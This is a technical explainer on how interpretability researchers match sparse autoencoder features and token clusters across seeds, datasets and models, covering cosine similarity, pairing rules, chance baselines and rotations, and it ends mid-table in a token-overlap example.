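# Comparing unsupervised decompositions of neural network activations: how features and clusters are matched, and what match rates mean

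## What is being compared, and the choices behind a match rate

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of the work involves splitting the network's internal activity into parts that a person can recognise, such as one that responds to opening brackets in function calls or to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Several methods find such parts without labelled examples, so they are called unsupervised. The set of parts that a method produces is a decomposition. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that produce a decomposition by learning a large number of directions, while clustering methods produce one by sorting pieces of text into groups. Researchers usually check whether two decompositions contain the same parts by reporting a match rate, the fraction of parts in one that have a counterpart in the other.

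Researchers make such comparisons partly to learn whether the parts a method finds belong to the network or to the method. Some hope to list all the features of a model and then use the list for safety checks, such as confirming that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope assumes a single objective decomposition. They trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights. On the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the same assumption by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the added features improved the smaller SAE, which shows that its original set of features was incomplete.

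A comparison can also check a new method. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens by how a small language model responds to changes in its data, then looked for SAE features that pick out the same tokens. They found such a feature for 259 of their 510 clusters (50.8%). Comparisons also have a practical use, because interpreting features takes a great deal of work. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that researchers must repeat that work for every new SAE unless they can match the old features to the new ones. Edits raise the same problem, and Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asks whether removing a feature changes a vision model in the same way as removing its counterpart from another SAE.

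These uses need different degrees of agreement. A new method gains some credibility if its parts resemble known ones on most of their tokens, but transferring an edit requires a counterpart with the same effect on the network.

### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer it has one activation vector per token, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small language model often used in interpretability experiments, the list has 512 numbers. The vector depends on both the token and the text before it, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. Vision models work similarly, with one vector for each patch of an image.

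A single number in these lists is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the common explanation that networks represent concepts as directions, and fit in more concepts than there are numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If that is right, the useful parts to look for are directions.

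An SAE attempts this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. For every feature *i* it holds an encoder direction eᵢ, a decoder direction dᵢ and an offset bᵢ. Given an activation vector a, and a constant vector c that all features share, it computes

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (a − c) + bᵢ)

â = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The first line is the encoder. The product eᵢ · (a − c) is large when the activation vector points along the feature's encoder direction, and the ReLU function, max(0, …), turns negative products into zero. The result, zᵢ, is the feature's activation on that token. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each decoder direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to give a reconstruction â. The full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary. The SAEs that Gordon and colleagues used have 32,768 features for vectors of 512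 numbers, or 64 features per number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this width is a chosen setting of the method, not an estimate of how many features the model has.

With so many directions available, a great many combinations would reconstruct the same vector, and the SAE needs a rule that favours combinations with few active features. The older rule adds a penalty to the training objective:

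‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and the constant λ sets the tradeoff between less error and less activation. Either the decoder directions must have a fixed length or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction long. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with this kind of penalty, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of dictionaries of roughly 1 million to 34 million.

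The L1 penalty has the side effect of pushing all activations towards zero, including those that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise reconstruction error. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

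The choice between these rules affects comparisons. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's activation on a given input depends only on that feature's own parameters. Under TopK it also depends on the other features, because only the largest activations are kept. Two TopK SAEs could contain the same encoder direction but have it active on different tokens because the rest of the dictionary differs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted a feature as stable if it reappeared under at least 95% of the other seeds. With ReLU and an L1 penalty (about 62 active features per token), 81% of features were stable, compared with 52% with TopK (64 active). However, the TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better (89% of the variance against 83%), so a higher match rate does not by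 itself identify the better dictionary.

### Clusters of tokens

Clustering sorts items into groups instead of writing them as sums. In k-means, the best-known version, the user picks the number of groups, and the algorithm places a centre for each to minimise the total squared distance from the vectors to their nearest centres. Each vector then belongs to the group with the nearest centre. If an SAE had to use exactly one feature per token, always with activation 1, its reconstruction error would be the quantity that k-means minimises, so *SplInterp* (2025) treats SAEs as a generalisation of k-means.

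The generalisation adds overlap. An SAE can represent several factors as present at once, while a clustering or mixture model selects one. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) calls these "co-presence" and "selection". If a mixture model assigns a token 60% to one group and 40% to another, the split expresses uncertainty about which group is right, not the presence of both. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for the opening bracket in f(x) and the one in a list of answers that begins with (a). An SAE could have one feature active on both brackets, plus others active only in mathematics or only in lists. A cluster may therefore match one of several features that are active on its tokens, and a failed match need not mean that the SAE has missed the pattern.

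Their clusters differ from k-means groups in two other ways. The clustered vectors are susceptibilities, which measure how each component of the model responds when one token in context gets more weight in the data. The algorithm also leaves some tokens out, because it discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens and skips the large dense region where it finds no clear boundary.

Some methods sit between the two families. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions with soft boundaries and gives each region its own small set of directions, so each part of the decomposition has both a location and directions.

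### What can be compared with what

An SAE feature has two directions and an activation on every token, while a cluster has a set of tokens and, in some methods, a centre. The table shows the consequences for the most common pairings.

| Decompositions | Direct comparison | Translation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on the same layer of one model | Directions, or activations on the same text | None |
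| SAEs on two different models | Activations on the same text, if both models split it into the same tokens | Directions first need a map from one model's space to the other's |
| Two clusterings of the same tokens | Tokens in common | None |
| k-means clusters and an SAE on the same layer | Centres and decoder directions have equal length, but a centre is a position and a decoder direction is something added | For overlap, a cutoff above which a feature counts as active |
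| Response-based clusters and an SAE | None | Run the SAE on the clusters' tokens |

The last row covers the comparison by Gordon and colleagues. They have 32 numbers for each token, one per component of the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M, while the SAE's directions have 512 numbers and come from Pythia-70M, so no angle between the two is defined. But the two models share a tokenizer, so the same tokens can be used in both. The comparison takes up to 30 of a cluster's tokens with their surrounding text, runs Pythia-70M and its SAEs (layers 2 to 4) on them, and counts how often a feature is unusually active exactly at the cluster's token. The feature matches if this happens at least 80% of the time. This method requires cutoffs for "unusually active" and "often enough" that a comparison of directions would not need.

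Matching features by decoder direction also has a weakness, because the direction determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction but not which inputs activate it. Li demonstrated this by altering copies of SAEs, keeping every decoder direction in place but moving the encoder directions and offsets to other features. Every feature still had a perfect counterpart by decoder direction, but removing a feature never changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing its counterpart.

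### Why features cannot be compared by number

Feature 834 of one SAE has no special relation to feature 834 of another, because the reconstruction is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. Reordering the encoder directions at random, and the decoder directions in the same way, leaves the SAE's function and features unchanged, but an index-by-index comparison with the original would show almost no agreement. A dictionary of *n* features has *n*! possible orderings, and there is no reason to expect training from a new seed to produce the same one.

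Differences in scale can also be spurious. With ReLU, multiplying a feature's encoder direction and offset by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Fixing the length of the decoder directions removes these differences, and a similarity score that ignores length is unaffected by them. Song and colleagues define two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the features of one can produce the other. Any sensible matching procedure should find full agreement between an SAE and a shuffled, rescaled copy of it.

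### The choices behind the number

Since the order of items in a decomposition is arbitrary, comparing two decompositions requires a rule for pairing their items. Every match rate depends on this rule, a similarity score, a threshold and the set of items counted. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the decompositions stay the same.

The usual similarity score for directions is the cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers may compute it for decoder directions, encoder directions or both. Some, including Song and colleagues, take its absolute value, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is generous for SAEs because their activations are never negative, so two features with opposite decoder directions always push the reconstruction in opposite ways. For clusters, and for features treated as sets of tokens,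 the score is some form of activation overlap.

The pairing rule determines whether several items may share a counterpart. Suppose dictionary A has features A1 and A2, and dictionary B has B1 and B2. A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1, A2 has 0.8 to B1, and both have 0.2 to B2. Under the best-match rule, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and at a threshold of 0.7 the match rate for A is 100%. One-to-one matching uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Only the first pair passes the threshold, so the rate drops to 50%. The best-match rule also gives 50% when the rate is computed for B, because B2 has a similarity of only 0.2 to each feature in A.

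In practice the two rules often give similar results. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from best match to one-to-one, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference. Both comparisons used SAEs of equal size. When the sizes are unequal, the rules must give different results. If one dictionary has 4,000 features and the other 16,000, one-to-one matching can pair at most a quarter of the larger dictionary's features, however similar the two dictionaries are.

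The usual threshold for cosines is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two directions at that angle are clearly related but far from identical. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the stable share for every type of SAE but doesn't change how the types rank. A paper can report results at several thresholds, as *PhysSAE* (2026) does with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, or report the average similarity without a threshold. An average hides the distribution, however, since a mean cosine of 0.8 could come from a dictionary in which every feature has a counterpart at 0.8, or from one in which four fifths match perfectly and the rest not at all.

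The same pair of SAEs can get different match scores depending on these choices. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines three: the mean best-match cosine, the fraction of features whose best-match cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter fraction whose encoder and decoder matchings give the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. It includes only features it defines as alive, meaning that their encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1 with each other.

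Such filters can matter a lot, because large SAEs often contain many dead features, which almost never activate. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, compared with 2% in their smallest. A match rate computed over all features of the largest SAE would mostly describe directions that contribute almost nothing to its reconstructions.

Which side is counted matters just as much. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in early layers, over 80% of the features in a smaller dictionary had a counterpart in a larger one with a cosine above 0.9. One can infer little from this about how much of the larger dictionary the smaller one covers. The cluster comparison by Gordon and colleagues is even more one-sided. Their rate is the share of clusters that have a match, and each matched cluster is paired with one feature.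 The three SAEs together have 98,304 features, so at most 0.3% of them appear in a pair.

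## Comparing directions by cosine similarity

For directions u and v from two SAEs on the same layer, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of length. Most SAEs keep their decoder directions at length 1, in which case the cosine is u · v. Computing the cosine between every feature of dictionary A and every feature of dictionary B gives a similarity matrix, with a row for each feature of A and a column for each feature of B. For two dictionaries of 32,768 features, the matrix has about a billion entries, so a comparison needs a way to summarise it.

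### Pairing rules and a worked example

The best-match rule takes the largest entry in each row. The average of these entries is the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are directions from dictionaries A and B, usually the decoder directions. Swapping A and B can change the score, so some papers average the scores from both orders.

One-to-one matching looks for the ordering π of dictionary B that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

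π* = the ordering π that maximises Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

Nobody could try all n! orderings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with n³. The two rules can disagree on several pairs at once, as in this matrix:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Under the best-match rule, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and A3 pairs with B2. The MMCS is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83, and all three features pass a threshold of 0.7. Of the six possible one-to-one matchings, the one with the highest total similarity, 2.25, pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. The mean drops to 0.75, and A3 now fails the threshold.

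This solution does not include the largest entry in the matrix, 0.90. Matching A1 to B1 would leave A2 with a very poor match, and the best total would be 1.85. A1 is therefore matched to B2, which is A3's nearest neighbour, so A3 has to be matched elsewhere even though A2 and A3 have different nearest neighbours. The algorithm maximises the total and ignores the threshold, so a conflict elsewhere in the matrix can prevent a feature from being matched to a close counterpart.

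Real dictionaries contain such conflicts, especially when their sizes differ. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, compares SAEs with 3,072 and 12,288 features on GPT-2 small under the best-match rule. It finds that 89% of the smaller dictionary's features and 26% of the larger one's have a match in the other dictionary. Since 26% of 12,288 is more than 3,100 features, and the smaller dictionary has only 3,072, some of the larger dictionary's features must share a match.

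For dictionaries of equal size, the choice of rule matters less and may depend on running time and memory. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo and Belrose paper, reports in a blog post that the Hungarian algorithm took 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory on SAEs with 131,000 features. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the dictionary would multiply the time by about eight. The best-match rule needs only the largest entry in each row and can process the matrix in pieces.

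### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (the block of neurons inside a layer). Each SAE had 32,768 features. The two were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from the same rule, applied to SAEs with 131,000 features.

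The cosines of the matched pairs fall into two groups, averaging 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agree on the partner and 0.33 where they disagree. EleutherAI reports that the threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features on which the matchings disagree. Also requiring the matchings to agree therefore removes few further features.

Agreement between the two matchings means little without a threshold on cosine similarity. In these SAEs the decoder starts out as a copy of the encoder, so the similarity matrix between two untrained SAEs would be the same for encoder and decoder directions. The two matchings would then agree on every feature, even though neither SAE had learnt anything. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, both on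 the language model Gemma-2-2B. The matchings agreed for 67% of the features, but only 2% also had both cosines above 0.7.

The 42% figure is uncertain, because the earlier post by EleutherAI reported 53% under the same rule for a pair of SAEs with the same size, layer and amount of training data. Neither document explains the gap, which is a reason not to make much of differences of a few percentage points between studies.

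Comparing SAEs from more seeds finds counterparts for more features, but the gains are slow. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, matched features between each of the 36 pairs, and measured the fraction of an SAE's features that had no counterpart in any of the others. That fraction is 58% with two SAEs and still about 35% with nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero, so they expect that some features would never have a counterpart, however many SAEs were trained, though this is an extrapolation from nine runs. Many of the features without a counterpart were still interpretable.

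The 35% figure also doesn't show how many features appear in all nine SAEs, because a feature counts as matched if it has a counterpart in just one of the other eight. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if it has a match in every other SAE and unstable if it has none. It leaves features with only some matches unlabelled.

Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to have a counterpart in all eight other SAEs, while the rarest tended to have none. However, many features without a counterpart were active more often than the average feature with a counterpart in all eight.

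### Size, sparsity, training time and SAE type

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings one at a time on Pythia-160M. The fraction of shared features was smaller for larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs with a larger *k*, which keep more features active on each token, and it rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

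*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* also reports lower match rates for larger dictionaries. On GPT-2 small, two seeds matched for 83% of features at a dictionary size of 3,072, 66% at 6,144 and 55% at 12,288. The author had expected the reverse, because if a model had one ideal set of features and small dictionaries each caught a different part of it, larger dictionaries would overlap more. The decline fits better with the idea that features split into finer ones in larger dictionaries, and split differently for each seed.

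Larger dictionaries can share more features even when their match rate is lower. In the GPT-2 figures, 83% of 3,072 features is about 2,560, and 55% of 12,288 is about 6,740. The larger dictionaries also have many more features that only one of them contains.

The drop from 42% on Pythia-160M to 30% on Llama 3 8B can't be attributed to the larger language model alone, because the Llama SAEs also had four times as many features. EleutherAI found low overlap on Pythia-160M too when the SAEs had 131,000 features. At that size, more than 30% of features failed to get the same partner in both matchings, even without the cosine threshold.

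Paulo and Belrose also found that, on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier work by Braun and colleagues (2024), and later by Leask, reported that over 90% of features reappeared across seeds on GPT-2. Their SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty and had smaller dictionaries, and both choices raise the rate. The earlier rates and the 42% can all be correct because they describe different SAEs.

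Training time needs separating from the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues kept the rest of the training set-up fixed and varied how many fresh activations the SAE received. The strict match rate with the 500-million-token reference rose at each step for both types of SAE:

| Fresh tokens | BatchTopK, strictly shared | ReLU, strictly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
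| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Over the same range, the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions almost equally well. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained by the usual measure of quality while its individual directions are still changing.

### SAEs that start from the same weights

A high match rate is weak evidence about the network if both SAEs started from the same random weights. Each feature then starts in the same direction in both SAEs, and if training moves it only part of the way to where it would eventually settle, the two copies stay similar because of their shared starting point. A feature counts as shared if training finds it from different starting weights.

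Paulo and Belrose identify a case where this probably happened. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models, with encouraging results. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. The layers may well share features, but we can't tell from the match rate how much of the matching is due to the shared seed.

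In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) raise a similar objection to archetypal SAEs, a variant designed to be more stable. They attribute the reported stability to the starting directions, which came from the same k-means clustering in every run and so would be the same even if the seeds differed.

Ghosh and colleagues probably also started the SAEs they compared from the same weights. They print three example pairs from their ReLU SAEs, and in two of them the matched features have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the starting weights were independent, the chance of this would be below 1 in 16,000 for each pair, because each SAE has at least 16,000 features. One of the two pairs has an average cosine of at most 0.2, and the descriptions of its features have little in common. The trend with more data still holds, since every run in the series had the same advantage,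 but the match rates are not comparable with the 42% for different seeds.

### What chance alone would give

Two unrelated dictionaries would still have best-match cosines above zero, because the largest of many random numbers is rarely small. Suppose dictionary B consisted of F random directions in d dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and one of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d and a roughly normal distribution. The largest of F draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two gives

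best match by chance ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

The Pythia-160M comparison has F = 32,768 and d = 768, so ln F is 10.4 and the formula gives √(20.8 / 768), or 0.16. This is slightly too high, as the true average is closer to 0.15. The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Doubling F 
raises the result only to 0.17, while dividing d by four doubles it.

Such random directions would almost never reach a threshold of 0.7, which in 768 dimensions is 19 standard deviations above the mean, so practically none of the 42% could come from chance in this sense. An average cosine is easier to misread. *PhysSAE* compares SAEs on networks that solve differential equations, with 512 features in 128 dimensions, and reports a mean matched cosine between 0.33 and 0.37. The formula gives 0.31 for random directions. *PhysSAE* takes the low cosines to mean that different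 seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. But apart from the 1–2% of features above 0.7, the cosines would look much the same if the dictionaries had nothing in common.

Random directions are also too weak a baseline, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. To reduce its error, an SAE has to place its decoder directions where the activations vary, so two SAEs can have similar directions merely because both dictionaries are concentrated in the same part of the space. If the activations of Pythia-160M effectively filled only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give a chance level of 0.46 instead of 0.16. This concentration may be why the pairs on which the two matchings disagreed still had an average cosine of 0.33, about twice the chance level of 0.16.

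A stricter baseline keeps the uneven spread and removes the rest of the structure. Li draws artificial tokens from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the layer's real tokens. The covariance measures how much each dimension varies and how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. Agreement between SAEs trained on these artificial tokens can't come from concepts in the data, because the tokens contain none.

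### Agreement measured against random dictionaries

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports agreement between seeds as a multiple of the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) expected by chance. Liu derives this chance level, the expected MMCS of random dictionaries, from the statistics of the largest of many cosines. The predicted values were within 0.03% of simulated ones for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

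The main experiment uses a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with activation vectors of 128 numbers. The reconstruction error of its TopK SAEs stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point, SAEs trained from different seeds agreed no better than random dictionaries, so stopping there would have suggested that they had nothing in common. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level.

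Liu also trained SAEs on three Pythia models. With enough training, agreement on layer 21 of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every dictionary size tested. In shorter runs, agreement had appeared to break down beyond a certain dictionary size, but this limit disappeared with longer training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which may be partly because larger SAEs take longer to converge. The two results don't directly conflict, because Liu measured average cosine similarity relative to chance, while Paulo and Belrose counted features above a threshold.

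Multiples of the random level must be compared across models with care, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. In the arithmetic model, where the random level is 0.30, no score can be more than 3.3 times random. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and a random level of at most about 0.13 for dictionaries of the sizes in the experiment, so its 4.7 times random corresponds to an MMCS of roughly 0.6 at most. This is lower than the arithmetic model's 0.73, even though the multiple is larger.

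Liu also found that high agreement early in training can be temporary. Some training recipes resample dead features, giving them new directions partway through. With resampling, the MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without it. The jump may have occurred because resampling commonly points dead features at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and two runs on the same data would probably pick similar inputs.

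### Training SAEs to agree

If training runs with different seeds learn different features because the objective allows too many solutions, an extra constraint might make the features more consistent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, an L2 penalty (on the squared weights) raised the share of strictly shared features across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The average best-match cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

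Both figures cover only live features, and the penalty leaves about 90% of the dictionary dead. In the SAEs with 40 active features per token, all 16,384 features were alive without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number of strictly shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the more than tenfold rise in the percentage. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from the smaller effective dictionary, which would fit the effect of size that Paulo and Belrose found. It leaves testing this with an ordinary SAE of about 1,500 features to future work.

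The same paper includes a smaller experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, in which some scores rise while others fall. All the SAEs below have decoder directions of length 1 and a decoder that starts as a copy of the encoder.

| Weight penalty | Mean best-match cosine | Best match above 0.7 | Strictly shared, all features | Strictly shared, alive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
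| None | 0.48 | 48% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 0.55 | 52% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 0.39 | 43% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

The L2 penalty lowers the average cosine between seeds but raises the strict count over all features about sevenfold. The columns differ even more in the row without a penalty, where nearly half of the features have a close decoder counterpart but fewer than one in fifty pass the strict rule. A paper that reported only one of these columns could conclude that the penalty either increases or decreases agreement between seeds, depending on the column.

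Brzozowski and Chung constrain the relation between a feature's two directions instead. They observed that the product eᵢ · dᵢ of encoder and decoder direction tends to be either near 1 or near 0, and that features with a higher product tend to have a closer counterpart in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65). Their aligned training fixes the product at exactly 1 for every feature. It learns a free vector for each feature and adds whatever multiple of the decoder direction brings the product to 1:

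eᵢ = vᵢ + ((1 − vᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with 65,000 features agreed more closely across seeds with aligned training than with ordinary training, at every stage of training. A shrinking dictionary can't explain this, because aligned training reduced dead features to almost none. However, the SAEs saw 50 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Agreement takes a long time to develop, so part of the gain may come from reaching the same level sooner.

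Marks and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs in parallel with a term that rewards them for having similar features. A match rate between SAEs from the same parallel run therefore measures how well the reward worked and can't count as independent rediscovery. A fair test would compare SAEs from separate parallel runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding as a more consistent alternative to SAEs. For comparison, it reports a mean matched cosine of 0.525 for ReLU SAEs on the vision model CLIP. Pairing features by the images that activate them, instead of by direction, gave a cosine of 0.496, so the low agreement did not depend on the pairing method.

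### SAEs trained on different text

The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared were all trained on the same text. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* also varies the training text, keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the layer fixed. It uses web text (OpenWebText and RedPajama), the Pile (a mixed collection), and TinyStories (synthetic children's stories).

| Change between the two SAEs | Match rate |
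|---|---|
| Seed only, OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, TinyStories | 56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

Every change of dataset lowered the match rate more than a change of seed did, and the children's stories lowered it most. The SAEs for the Pile and RedPajama reached only 29%, although they had the same seed, which should have helped them match. A dictionary evidently depends on the text the SAE was trained on as well as on the model. This doesn't imply that the features are artefacts. Even if the model represents legal citations, a direction for them doesn't help an SAE reconstruct activations from text that contains none.

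The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the post covers one layer of one small model, with few training runs per setting. The author also notes that the best-match rule may slightly inflate all the rates.

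## Comparing activations on the same text

The cosine between two directions is meaningful only if both are expressed in the same coordinates, which separately trained models generally do not share. Their vectors may have different numbers of entries (512 in Pythia-70M, 768 in Pythia-160M), and even when the numbers match, the cosine can be meaningless.

To see why, imagine rotating all of a model's activation vectors in the same way and adjusting its weights to compensate. The rotated model would give the same output on every text (exactly so if one first merges the scaling factors of its normalisation steps into the neighbouring weights). If an SAE's directions rotate along with the vectors, its feature activations stay the same too, because a rotation R preserves products:

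(eR) · (aR) = e · a

Rotating a two-dimensional activation space by 90 degrees moves a feature's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0, but the feature still activates on the same tokens with the same strength.

Comparing activations avoids this problem because each feature yields one number per token, regardless of which coordinates its model uses. The two models only need to split the text into the same tokens.

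### An unknown rotation between models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that separately trained models differ by such a rotation. McCann, an independent researcher, also presented the argument in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The experiments cover nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds and a 104,000-parameter transformer trained on sequences of brackets.

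McCann trained an SAE on each copy and first compared decoder directions. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the mean best-match cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann then ran one copy's SAE on another copy's activations and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always outputting the average vector. In the later layers it was negative, as low as −2.11 on average.

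A single rotation for each pair of models largely repaired this. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation that brings one model's vectors as close as possible to the other's:

R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

Corresponding rows of A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' vectors for the same token. The rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity was 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and their angles were distributed like those of random rotations. Coordinates may also drift within a single training run. An SAE failed in the same way when McCann moved it between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia model, and a rotation again restored most of the lost performance, though this evidence comes from a single pair of checkpoints.

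The high cosines are hard to reconcile with this account, because if a random rotation separates two models, decoder directions from independently trained SAEs should match no better than chance. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the size in McCann's tests of Pythia activations, the chance formula gives a best-match cosine of about 0.18, not 0.9. McCann doesn't explain the difference or state how the SAEs were initialised. The similarity may come from shared starting weights, since the SAEs had only about 65,000 tokens in the Pythia sample to train on and may not have moved far from those weights.

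Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that two models share features. On the tiny transformer, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, only slightly below the 0.976 to 0.990 for another seed's activations after rotation. An SAE can evidently reconstruct vectors well even if they have none of the structure its features are supposed to capture.

McCann's comparison of individual features is more informative. McCann runs the same SAE on two copies of Pythia-70M and correlates each feature's activations across tokens. A correlation of 1 means that the activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Depending on the layer, the mean correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. McCann concludes that the rotation accounts for most of the difference between models.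 But even after the rotation, only about half of the features reached a correlation of 0.5 in the best layer, and 15% did in the worst. The results are stronger evidence that the coordinates change greatly between seeds than that the features are universal once this change is corrected for. McCann has invited scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random, and has not tested models with 10 billion parameters or more.

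### Counting shared tokens

The simplest way to compare activations is to treat a feature as the set of tokens on which it is active. This also makes it comparable to a cluster, which is a set of tokens already. If C is the set of tokens in the cluster and F the set on which the feature is active, three common measures are

recall = |C ∩ F| / |C|

precision = |C ∩ F| / |F|

Jaccard overlap = |C ∩ F| / |C ∪ F|

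Here C ∩ F contains the tokens in both sets, and C ∪ F contains the tokens in at least one. Recall is the share of the cluster's tokens on which the feature is active, and precision is the share of the feature's active tokens that lie in the cluster. Jaccard overlap stays the same if the two sets are swapped, and it is 1 only if they are identical.

Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a cluster. A feature is active on 1,000 tokens, including 90 in the cluster:

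| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Outside the cluster | 910 | 98,990 | 99,900 |
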